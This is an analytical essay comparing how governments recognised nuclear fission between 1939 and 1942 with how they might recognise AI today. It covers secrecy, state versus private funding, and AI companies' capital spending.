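# Where the early history of nuclear fission fails as a guide to government awareness of AI

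## How governments recognised fission, 1939 to 1942, and the model taken from it

Between 1939 and 1942 the governments of Germany, Britain, the United States and several other countries learned that splitting uranium atoms might yield a bomb. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often use the episode to predict that states will notice powerful AI late, on the word of a few scientists, and then commit all their resources to it. Most people know the episode from its ending, the Manhattan Project, the American programme of 1942 to 1945 that built the first atomic bombs. The years before the project were slower and more public, and for most of them nobody knew whether a bomb would work.

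### Fission and the chain reaction

In nuclear fission, a neutron strikes the nucleus, the dense core of an atom, and splits it. The neutron has no electric charge, so the positively charged nucleus does not repel it. The fragments together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy. One atom releases far too little energy to be useful. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) writes that the process had to be scaled up by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

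A chain reaction can turn one fission into many. A uranium nucleus that splits also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes *k* more on average, one fission becomes *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* rounds. With *k* = 2, the count passes 10²⁰ in 67 rounds. With *k* below 1, the reaction dies out. This happens in a small lump because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain the reaction.

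No amount of natural uranium will explode. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, a variant (isotope) that makes up 0.7 percent of the metal, and no chemical process can extract it because it is chemically identical to the rest. A bomb also needs fast neutrons. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official American history, explains that with slow neutrons the metal might blow itself apart before the reaction had gone far. To decide in 1940 whether to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, an official therefore needed to know how many kilograms of uranium-235 it required and whether anyone could separate that much in time.

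### Three stages of recognition

A government recognises a technology in three stages. The first is attention, when officials have heard of the technology. The second is belief, when they think it is real and important. The third is commitment, when they devote resources or authority to it at scale. A government can stop at any stage, and two of its offices can be at different stages at the same time.

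The recognition lag is the time between a capability existing and a government believing in it or acting on it. Fission fits this definition awkwardly. No atomic bomb existed until the summer of 1945, almost three years after the American government had committed itself to building one, so the lag was negative if measured from the weapon. People who cite the case measure the lag from the discovery of fission, or from the first sound calculation that a bomb was feasible, when there was knowledge but not yet a capability.

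### The chronology, country by country

The dates in the table come mostly from Ord and Gosling. The German dates also draw on the historian Horst Kant's *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2002) and Popp and de Klerk's *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023). Assigning the dates to stages is a matter of judgement, and some of the placings are open to argument.

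| Date | Event | Where governments stood |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin; a German journal carries the result on 6 January 1939 | No government at any stage |
| 18 March and 22 April 1939 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris publishes two papers in *Nature*; the second reports enough neutrons per fission for a chain reaction | Germany: attention |
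| Late April 1939 | German experts hold a secret meeting on fission | Germany: attention |
| September 1939 | War begins; German army ordnance takes over the research | Germany: belief, in army ordnance only. Soviet Union: attention |
| October 1939 | Albert Einstein's letter reaches President Roosevelt on the 11th; the Uranium Committee first meets on the 21st | United States: attention. Germany and Soviet Union: unchanged |
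| Spring 1940 | Britain sets up the MAUD Committee to study a uranium bomb; France obtains Norway's stock of heavy water, a material for reactors | Britain: attention. France: belief, until its defeat in June. Others: unchanged |
| July 1941 | The MAUD report judges a bomb feasible | Britain: belief. Japan: belief during the year. Germany: belief, in the army. United States and Soviet Union: attention |
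| October and November 1941 | Roosevelt hears the British findings; an American scientific committee confirms them in the main | United States: belief. Others: unchanged |
| September 1942 | The American project gets a general, Leslie Groves, and a top priority rating | United States: commitment. Britain, Germany and Japan: belief. Soviet Union: attention |

The German government was the first to hear about fission, about four months after the discovery. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, informed the education ministry in April 1939. On 24 April the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the War Ministry that the first country to use the new explosive would have an "unsurpassable advantage", in the translation given by the South African Military History Society. Ord dates a meeting of experts to 29 April and says a secret war-office project followed immediately. Popp and de Klerk date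 the meeting to 24 April and attribute it to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. Kant adds that the army seemed uninterested at first and did not answer Harteck until 22 August.

The German accounts differ less than they appear to. According to Popp and de Klerk, the head of army research told his staff in the spring to collect everything published on fission, and on 15 June the army founded a small nuclear section. The army could have done both and still not thought the matter worth a reply to a professor, because it was following the research but was not yet convinced. It became convinced shortly before the invasion of Poland, but the belief did not spread beyond one department. Popp and de Klerk find no National Socialist leader interested in a bomb until Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942, by which time the army had given up the project.

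The American placing for October 1939 rests on Roosevelt's reply to Einstein. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), he called Einstein's material "of such import" that he had convened a board to investigate it. This board, the Uranium Committee, consisted of Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and Navy. The official account of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes its meetings as very informal. Roosevelt had heard of fission and thought it worth investigating, but for two years the government got little further. In May 1941 a review group under the physicist Arthur Compton urged a stronger effort over the next six months, the primary recommendation of Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*. But the group expected no bomb before 1945, and by Gosling's account it discussed bombs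 only in connection with slow neutrons; a slow-neutron bomb would not have worked.

The British had got the physics right. In 1940 two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out how small the critical mass might be, and the MAUD report put it at about ten kilograms, light enough for an existing aircraft to carry. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the head of the American government's wartime research, took these findings to Roosevelt. The president told him to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that explosive fission might within a few years become "the predominant factor in military action". Officials now thought a bomb was a real prospect, but they had not yet acted at scale.

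Britain's government believed in fission but could not commit the resources to develop it. Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* recounts that Winston Churchill decided in favour of the project before the official recommendations had reached him. But Britain was fighting for its survival and could not spare the factories, and it eventually sent its scientists to work under American leadership. France is a smaller example. Shortly before the German invasion of Norway in April 1940, the French warned the Norwegian government what its heavy water might be worth to a German weapons effort, and Norway gave up the stock, according to a history from Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee. The French evidently believed in the technology, but two months later their country was under occupation.

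The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but gave it low priority after Germany invaded in 1941. Japan's programme grew to about 100 researchers in 1941. Ord describes Germany, Britain and Japan as having achieved "moderate" political commitment, which counts as belief with a budget under the stricter definition of commitment used here. Only the United States went further before the end of 1942. The historian Mark Walker judges that the German and American projects were comparable, with similar results, until the summer of 1942. The difference after that was their governments' level of commitment.

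### How long the Americans took

Ord divides the six and a half years from the discovery to a working bomb into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. Half a year is a loose rounding, because more than nine months passed between the German publication and the first meeting of the Uranium Committee. The boundary between the second and third periods is a matter of choice. Ord sets it at September 1942, when Groves was appointed and the project received its priority rating. One could also pick January 1942, when Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK", or 28 December 1942, when the decision was made to go to full production. "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which describes a series of small commitments that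 made the December decision inevitable.

The middle period combines two stages. From October 1939 to October 1941, Washington was paying attention to fission but doing little else. For the last eleven months, it thought a bomb likely enough to plan for. The White House therefore took about ten months after the discovery to hear of fission, another 24 to reach that judgement, and another eleven to commit. More than half of the delay came after Roosevelt had heard of fission but before his government believed in a bomb, so ignorance of the possibility does not explain most of it. In those two years, the government lacked a reason to think that a bomb would be small enough, and ready soon enough, to matter in the war.

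### Secret, state-funded, discontinuous: which, and when

People often describe the bomb's development as secret, state-funded and discontinuous. "Discontinuous" here means that a measure of performance jumped far above its earlier trend. The three terms fit different years of that development.

In 1939 the science was public, and an official in Berlin or Washington could have learned the essentials from a newspaper. Hahn published his findings at once. That spring Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet, tried to get physicists to withhold their work voluntarily. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused, and publication went on freely for about another year, according to the Smyth Report. On 29 April the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of large fission explosions,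 and in August a German daily printed a popular article on the technical use of nuclear energy.

Secrecy came in unevenly after that. The German government stopped open publication in the autumn of 1939. The Americans followed in mid-1940, a step that Gosling credits to Bush and Popp and de Klerk describe as an agreement among the scientists. Frisch and Peierls never published their calculation. Even so, a German journal printed a paper on neptunium, the element next to plutonium, in 1942. The MAUD report, also secret, conceded that its line of work would probably occur to "any capable physicist" (text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum).

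State funding has a similar history. In 1939 and 1940 American academics did most of the work in university laboratories, funded mainly by private foundations. The first federal outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. The research became state-funded in the United States during 1941 and 1942. This was true of Germany earlier, though the sums were small because the army provided materials and equipment and the scientists still drew their normal salaries.

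"Discontinuous" describes two moments: the sudden discovery of fission, before the period of recognition, and the jump in explosive power in 1945, after it. Enrico Fermi had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, and only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission became known. Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently. Between the discovery and 1945, knowledge grew by ordinary steps. Physicists learned which isotope splits with slow neutrons in March 1940 and how plutonium behaves in spring 1941, and an American estimate in November 1941 put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms.

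Together, the three adjectives describe the Manhattan Project, which began after the American government had recognised fission. While officials were still making up their minds, the work was mostly cheap, gradual, and open or only partly closed.

### The fission model

The fission model is the expectation, drawn from 1939 to 1942, that a state learns of a decisive technology late, through a few experts, and then takes it over. Put as separate claims, it comes to this:

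1. The state pays. Development at full scale costs more than anyone else will spend, so a technology that the government has not recognised stays in the laboratory.
2. Outsiders lose sight of the work. The basic science is public, but once its military value is plain, researchers and then officials close it off, and a government with no insiders of its own has little to go on.
3. The capability arrives in one jump. No weaker version of the weapon comes first, so officials have no trend in performance to watch.
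4. A few experts do the convincing, and they do it with calculations, because they have no working device to show. How long recognition takes depends on whether they reach the right official.
5. War, or the fear of a rival, turns belief into commitment.
6. Once committed, the state takes the technology over: the people, the materials, the secrets and the decisions about use.

The evidence for these is uneven even within the history of fission. The first and the last describe the United States well, but by the end of 1942 they applied to none of the other five countries, which had stopped at attention or belief or had dropped out. The familiar model is based on the United States, the one country that succeeded. A model built from all six would predict that most states hear of a decisive technology fairly soon, believe in it half-heartedly and never take it over.

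The six cases are also not independent of one another. Ord calls the wartime programmes something of a natural experiment, because five major powers attempted the same thing. That description is fair for engineering problems such as separating isotopes, but weaker for recognition, because all the governments started from the same published papers, the same war affected most of them, and the Americans came to believe largely because the British already did.

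### Who applies the history to AI, and what for

People who build AI have used the comparison for years. Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023) reported that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had framed the risks of their work in nuclear terms, and that histories of the Manhattan Project had become required reading among some researchers. Politicians and officials use the comparison too. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The US Department of Energy has called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race. The Common Dreams opinion piece *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* attacks that call as a revival of the arms race.

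The fullest survey of the scholarship is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz. She searched academic databases and the web for works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain to advise on AI, and found 43. She sorts them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Most of this work concerns the later nuclear age of treaties, inspectors and reactor regulators. For the years between the discovery of fission and the first test, Hatz names three studies: one by Katja Grace on Szilard's attempts at secrecy and at alerting policymakers, one by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on early proposals for international control, and Ord's.

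These three focus mostly on secrecy and control. Ord, for instance, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive. If ideas leaked even from Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, a leading AI developer could not count on a long head start to make its systems safe. How quickly governments recognise a technology's importance is a side issue in this literature, although it is perhaps the lesson general readers are most likely to take from the story.

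Critics of the analogy usually list differences: AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology; software is hard to detect; private firms lead the research; and experts disagree about the risks. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, conclude from such a list that the differences outweigh the similarities. They point out that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two, and that no clear line separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, whereas enriching uranium to bomb grade separates weapons work from power generation.

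Hatz answers that much of the literature does not need AI and nuclear technology to be alike. She finds three uses for the comparison that remain even if the technologies differ greatly. Nuclear history gives analysts terms, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the nuclear one. It provides warnings from past failures, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. It also widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because serious statesmen once considered handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international body.

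The defence is sound as far as it goes, but Hatz's sample limits it. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Most of the remaining authors had already decided the comparison was worthwhile, so their finding it useful is weak evidence that it is.

The fission model is used to forecast that governments will notice AI late because they noticed fission late. Forecasting is not one of Hatz's three uses, and this forecast depends on the two cases being similar in whatever caused the delay. A writer can use the word "deterrence" for a world without warheads, but applying the 24 months that Washington took to move from attention to belief requires showing that whatever held officials back then is holding them back now.

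Ord presented the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warned against using it as a map to one's destination. Writing in 2022, he listed the major ways the analogy fails: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies might do the work that national programmes had done. He still thought the account was useful because it gives hints of dangers and strategies that people might otherwise miss.

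Historians have been more critical of the comparison, although they usually discuss the Manhattan Project rather than the three years before it. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina write that the project had its basic science finished before it began, a sharply defined technical problem, an unusual concentration of refugee and American talent, unprecedented funding, and the fear of a Nazi bomb. They argue that AI had none of these. They compared the project's cost, about $30 billion in present-day terms, with national AI strategies worth at most about $2 billion. The point about money no longer holds, because private investment in AI has since far exceeded both.

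Martin and Halina first argue that there is no theory of intelligence comparable to what physicists understood about the nucleus by 1939. That understanding let Frisch and Peierls work out on paper that a bomb was feasible, and made it possible to convince a government. If they are right, governments cannot be convinced about AI the way Britain was convinced about the bomb in 1941, and officials have to rely on something other than calculations from theory. The only similarity Martin and Halina grant is the discouraging one that scientists who create a technology have little say in how the authorities use it.

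Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), published by the Federation of American Scientists, is about calls for "new Manhattan Projects" in general, such as against cancer or for solar power, and not about AI. His first objection is that a public call for a Manhattan Project contradicts itself, because the original came out of private lobbying by well-connected insiders, and its security staff would have silenced anyone who campaigned for it openly. He then describes the consequences of the secrecy. Bush and Roosevelt deliberately kept Congress out, the budget grew to five times Bush's estimate, and a weapon that its advocates had wanted as a deterrent against Germany became, with little discussion, one for use against Japan. People who cite 1942 as the moment when a government finally recognised the importance of fission tend to leave this out, though it was part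 of the same event.

Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. The grid began in private hands, grew piecemeal, caused long quarrels over who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work at large scale. No one announced it in a letter to a president. Governments recognise a technology of that kind over decades and through many offices at once, and it would be hard to date that recognition to a particular month.

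## Who pays for the technology and what a late government misses

The electrical grid could start as a private business because customers paid for electric light while most of the grid was still unbuilt. Nobody would have paid for part of an atomic bomb. If a technology earns nothing until it is finished, someone has to believe in it enough to pay for all of it in advance, and for the bomb that had to be a government.

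### Why the bomb needed a convinced state

Early fission research was cheap. Physicists could split uranium, count the neutrons and estimate a critical mass with equipment that universities mostly already had. From October 1939 to September 1942, which Ord counts as a period of minor commitment, the American programme spent about $15 million. Over the next three years it spent about $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much.

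The jump came because a bomb needed kilograms of material that laboratories could make only in traces. Ord estimates that each uranium-235 bomb needed about ten tonnes of natural uranium. Only 0.7 percent of that, or some 70 kilograms, is uranium-235. Chemistry cannot separate it from the common isotope, so engineers had to use the difference in weight, which is only about one percent per atom. In gaseous diffusion, the main American method, operators pumped uranium as a gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. A university could test this principle, but a single pass achieves almost nothing, and no university could build a plant that repeated it thousands of times.

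Science was a small part of the Manhattan Project's cost. Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee, took 60 percent of the money. Hanford, in Washington state, where reactors turned uranium into plutonium for the other type of bomb, took another 20 percent. All the scientific work came to about 8 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of the cost of separating uranium by gaseous diffusion went into building the plant, so the government had to spend most of the money before the plant separated anything. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Spending peaked that year at about 0.4 percent of GDP.

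No company had a reason to fund the atomic bomb. The bomb had one possible customer and would earn nothing until it was complete, and before 1945 nobody could be certain it would work. Ord compares the decision to fund it to an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, because a government that spent too little would lose the money and still have no weapon. In Nextgov's *Funding the future*, former NASA official Jenn Gustetic says private investors accept risks about products, marketing and business models but are much less willing to pay to find out whether a technology can work at all. DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler worked on the Manhattan Project, but as contractors paid by the government.

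The scale was partly due to which methods of enriching uranium happened to work during the war, though. American, British and Soviet engineers all failed to get centrifuges working, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms collect at the outside. Small teams succeeded after the war with fairly minor changes, and their centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime engineers could have succeeded too if they had not settled on a basic design so early. Working centrifuges might have made a bomb affordable for a smaller country, but they would not have created a private market for one.

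### Who pays for frontier AI

Frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, also need industrial plant in the form of data centres full of specialised chips, and companies are paying for it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, meaning spending on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets, at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent in a year. The firms' forecasts for all of 2026 total between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). At their third-quarter rate, the four companies spend roughly $36 billion every sixteen days, which is TechRadar's figure for the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

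Shares of GDP make a fairer comparison because the American economy is much larger now. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) add the software and cloud company Oracle to the same four firms. The table compares their figures with Ord's for the bomb.

| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| American bomb programme, 1944 (peak year) | about $0.9 billion | 0.4% |
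| Five technology firms, 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| Five technology firms, 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| Five technology firms, 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| Five technology firms, 2026 (June forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |

These percentages overstate AI's share of the American economy because they compare the firms' worldwide spending with US GDP, and because some of the money goes on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. But even if everything the five firms spent in 2022 was unrelated to AI and is subtracted, the 2026 forecast still comes to 1.9 percent of GDP, almost five times the bomb's peak share. The forecasts have also been rising. In February, Fortune (2026) carried an estimate of $646 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP, from the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

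The table shows that companies can now raise a larger share of national output for a technology they believe in than the American government spent on the bomb in its most expensive year. It does not show that AI costs more to invent than the bomb did, because the Manhattan Project's budget paid for one weapon programme, whereas much of a data centre's work is answering customers.

Buchanan and Collins (2025) explain in *The AI Grand Bargain* that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use, but AI firms found paying users quickly, so capital markets are financing projects on a scale that would once have required a government. A model that falls well short of its developer's ambitions can still earn revenue and give investors some evidence about the next one, whereas a half-built separation plant makes no bombs. Investors also had a rule of thumb in the scaling laws, measurements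 published by OpenAI researchers in 2020 which showed that models improved predictably as developers used more computing power. This predictability reduced the kind of risk that Gustetic says private investors avoid.

AI developers still had to convince investors, but not officials. The fission model's first claim, that a technology stays in the laboratory if the government has not recognised it, is false for AI.

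### Buchanan's observation

Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, centres his account of why AI is hard to govern on its origins in the private sector. In Practical AI's *AI policy and the battle for computing power* (2026), a podcast interview, he calls AI probably the first revolutionary technology in about a hundred years to come from the private sector. He says nuclear technology, space flight, radar, satellites, GPS and jet aviation all depended in their early days on money from the Defense Department, though it did not necessarily invent them. The American government also paid for AI research in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, he says, but it had largely stopped by the 1990s, and the machine-learning boom that began around 2012 came from companies.

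The economist Ruttan made a similar list long before the boom. He traced five broad technologies largely to military research and purchasing: aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. Buchanan's wording varies. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he names the railroad as the last such private technology, which overlooks the electrical grid. The claim about a hundred years is safer and is enough for the argument.

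Buchanan advises AI companies, including Anthropic, and he and Collins want the government to help the industry with power, visas and security. A reader might discount that advice, but the companies' own accounts are enough to show who is paying for the technology.

Because the government neither makes nor funds AI, Buchanan argues, it lacks the built-in knowledge and control it had with earlier technologies. The officials who ran the Manhattan Project knew what it cost, who worked on it and which methods were failing, because they signed the contracts. Officials working on AI have to acquire that knowledge separately. Buchanan estimates that the Biden administration hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. By late 2025, according to Buchanan and Collins, many of the government's AI experts had left or lost their jobs.

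### What a year of delay does

The atomic bomb arrived about three years after the American government committed itself to building it, so committing a year later would have delayed the bomb by a year. With AI, companies determine when a capability arrives, and a government's delay does not postpone it. If the government commits itself a year later, the capability exists for another year without supervision.

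If Washington had committed to the bomb in September 1943 instead of September 1942, and building it had taken just as long, the first weapons would have been ready in the summer of 1946, a year after Japan surrendered. The delay might have been shorter, because scientists could have kept solving problems at little expense in the meantime. It might also have been much longer if the war had ended first and Congress had declined to pay for the rest. The timing of the Soviet bomb also depended on when the government committed. Soviet spies had supplied a great deal of the American work, but Moscow expanded its programme in earnest only after Hiroshima, and it first tested a bomb four years later, in 1949.

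If a government comes to believe in AI in October 2026 rather than October 2025, the companies will not have waited for it. The four that Fitzgerald follows were spending about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $210 billion a year later. Over those twelve months developers train new models, release some and use others internally, as they would have done anyway. The government loses a year in which it could have tested those models, trained staff to understand them and set conditions while the industry was about half the size.

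By the time a late government acts, companies have already signed contracts that settle some of the decisions it might have influenced. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, by Wachter and Wachter's count. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments. The government can still regulate data centres that a company has contracted for, but every condition it adds raises the cost of plans that the company, its suppliers and its lenders have already made.

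Government slowness delayed the bomb, so someone who feared nuclear weapons in 1940 had reason to be glad that the Uranium Committee was so slow. Someone who fears AI has no such reason, because when the government is slow, AI development stays on schedule with less supervision.

An alert government would not necessarily make AI safer. A government that believes in a technology may decide to speed it up, as Buchanan and Collins's proposals on electricity would do. If officials would not have used the extra year to supervise anything, losing it matters little. The argument is only that a government that would have supervised AI now loses time to do so when it notices late.

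This also explains why the American recognition lag for fission was negative when measured from the working weapon, meaning that recognition came before the weapon existed. A state that has to pay for a capability must recognise it first, so only another country's finished weapon can take it by surprise. With AI, a government can fail to recognise a finished capability that is already running inside its own borders, which could not have happened to Roosevelt's government with the bomb.

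### Where the contrast is weaker

Public money has supported AI throughout its history. The US Army funded ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, in 1943 to calculate artillery tables, and defence agencies funded early neural-network experiments in the late 1950s, according to Nextgov. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces federal support for computing research to successive crises, from the Second World War through Sputnik to worries about competitiveness. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, in *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*, credit America's present lead partly to decades of federal spending on basic research. A government that had refused to fund this research in 1958 might well have delayed AI by years.

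Universities and private foundations, however, funded most of the cheap early work on uranium, and the state paid for the expensive stage. AI funding has followed the reverse order, with the state paying for much of the cheap early work and companies now paying for the expensive stage. Delay matters most at the expensive stage, because a technology stops there if nobody is convinced to fund it. The officials who funded early computing also did not recognise AI in any useful sense, since they wanted artillery tables or an answer to Sputnik.

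Governments control some of what AI companies need. Buchanan and Collins argue that the private model of AI development is reaching its limits because only the state can provide or clear the way for enough electricity. They cite an Anthropic estimate that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net capacity from 2005 to 2020, and connecting a new data centre to the grid can take years of permits and studies. If Buchanan and Collins are right, a slow government does delay AI, because companies must wait for its permits.

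Spending since they wrote suggests the effect has been modest. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, but the four firms' combined spending still set a record that quarter. Power shortages can change where and how fast companies build, and they may matter more by 2028. So far they have not given officials anything like the control Roosevelt had in 1941, when the project could not go ahead without his approval.

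Chips are a stronger exception. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a mainstream political subject. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a small group of officials had arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide the matter. Here early recognition affected the pace of AI, but the AI was another country's. The controls had little bearing on whether American companies would build frontier models or on how closely anyone in Washington would watch them. (The government's legal powers over the companies themselves are a separate matter.)

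Defence contracts are small compared with the companies' own spending. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI companies in the last fiscal year, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. That is less than one percent of what Fitzgerald's four companies expect to spend in 2026, though the two groups of firms are not the same. Lauren Dailey, who had worked on the Pentagon's buying from Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. Its business has grown since, and a military customer learns things about a product that the public does not, but a customer of this size does not decide whether the product exists.

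President Trump's order of November 2025 creating the Genesis Mission called it comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Hamiltonian Journal points out that the mission is a scientific platform linking the government's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data, and that it has no mechanism for directing the private build-out of AI.

China divides the work between the state and private firms differently. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes private firms as still central to Chinese innovation, with the state supplying capital, subsidised computing power, infrastructure and research support. Buchanan and Collins add that the Chinese government has tied its AI companies to its security services. China also spends less. Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, puts its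 data-centre spending at roughly 0.4 percent of GDP. If the Chinese government lost interest, its companies would presumably slow down, since they would lose some of their capital and computing power, but they would not stop. The bomb, by contrast, would not have been built if the American government had remained unconvinced. The Chinese government would also be less likely than an American one to be taken by surprise, because it is already involved in the work.

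The American arrangement depends on investors continuing to pay, and some of the companies have begun to spend more than they bring in. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was about $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Fitzgerald still expects the four to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. Wachter and Wachter write that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match their spending. If investors lost confidence before profits caught up, the companies would have to cut back or ask a government for the money, and officials would again have to decide whether they believed in the technology before anyone could build its next stage.

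## What outsiders can see in open papers, public products and withheld models

A government that does not fund a technology has to learn about it from what the developers publish, sell or choose to tell it. The fission model's second claim is that this information soon becomes unavailable, and physicists and officials did close off fission research between 1939 and 1941. But the closure explains less than one would expect about which governments recognised the bomb, because foreign scientists overlooked a good deal of the published research and worked out many of the unpublished results themselves.

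### How fission research closed

Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the neutron chain reaction in 1934. In 1936, having learned that it could stay secret only if a government office held it, he gave it to the British Admiralty. The Admiralty had the central idea behind atomic weapons for more than two years before anyone discovered fission, but Ord finds that the patent played no part in Britain's realising the importance of those weapons in 1939.

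A bad cold delayed Szilard's 1939 appeal to Fermi and Joliot-Curie not to publish their results. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused, and after that the news could not be contained. Ord points out that both men had a conflict of interest, because they would lose credit for hard-won results if they kept them secret. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected on principle, because he thought science had to be completely open to rise above national disputes.

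Szilard had more success keeping later results unpublished. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause fission. The main candidates were heavy water, which was scarce, and the more plentiful graphite. Fermi found that graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish.

In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a letter written for the journal *Physical Review* and asked whether it should stay secret. The letter explained how to turn uranium-238, the common isotope, into what is now called plutonium. Turner saw this as a way to get explosive energy from the bulk of the metal. Szilard noticed a bigger advantage. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists could separate it from uranium, whereas they could not separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Turner agreed to delay publication.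 He had consulted Szilard because Szilard was known to worry about secrecy, so the secrecy campaign that failed in 1939 did achieve something a year later.

### What foreign readers missed and what they noticed

Fermi's silence about graphite may have been the most valuable of these secrets. German physicists also measured graphite but got the wrong answer, perhaps because their samples were impure, so they turned to heavy water. Their main source was a single plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water.

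However, Soviet physicists had also measured graphite correctly, and they published the result in *Physical Review* in 1940. The Germans appear to have overlooked it, and they might have overlooked an American figure too. But a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would presumably have had more German readers, so it is hard to say how much difference his silence made.

The Soviets did not benefit from their own measurement either, because they assumed that the uranium and graphite had to be evenly mixed, which works only with enriched uranium. Szilard had worked out in July 1939 that spheres of uranium spaced through the graphite would work better. Without that idea, the Soviet physicists concluded that they could not build a graphite reactor, even though their measurement was correct. They corrected the mistake in 1943, after spies told them that the Americans and British were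 building reactors with natural uranium.

With plutonium, too, published results mostly helped people who already knew what they were looking for. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other atomic scientists protested that the paper gave away a secret. Soviet scientists made some use of the paper three years later, after spies had told them why plutonium mattered. The Germans did not need Turner's letter, because they had worked out the same idea by July 1940.

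The open literature could also mislead. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate that put the critical mass at 44 tons, or 13 with a neutron reflector. No aircraft of the time could have carried either. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated the critical mass for fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 at "something like a pound or two", which they kept secret. Their figure was too low but much nearer the truth than Perrin's. An official who relied on the journals in the spring of 1940 would have had a credible published reason to think a bomb impractical.

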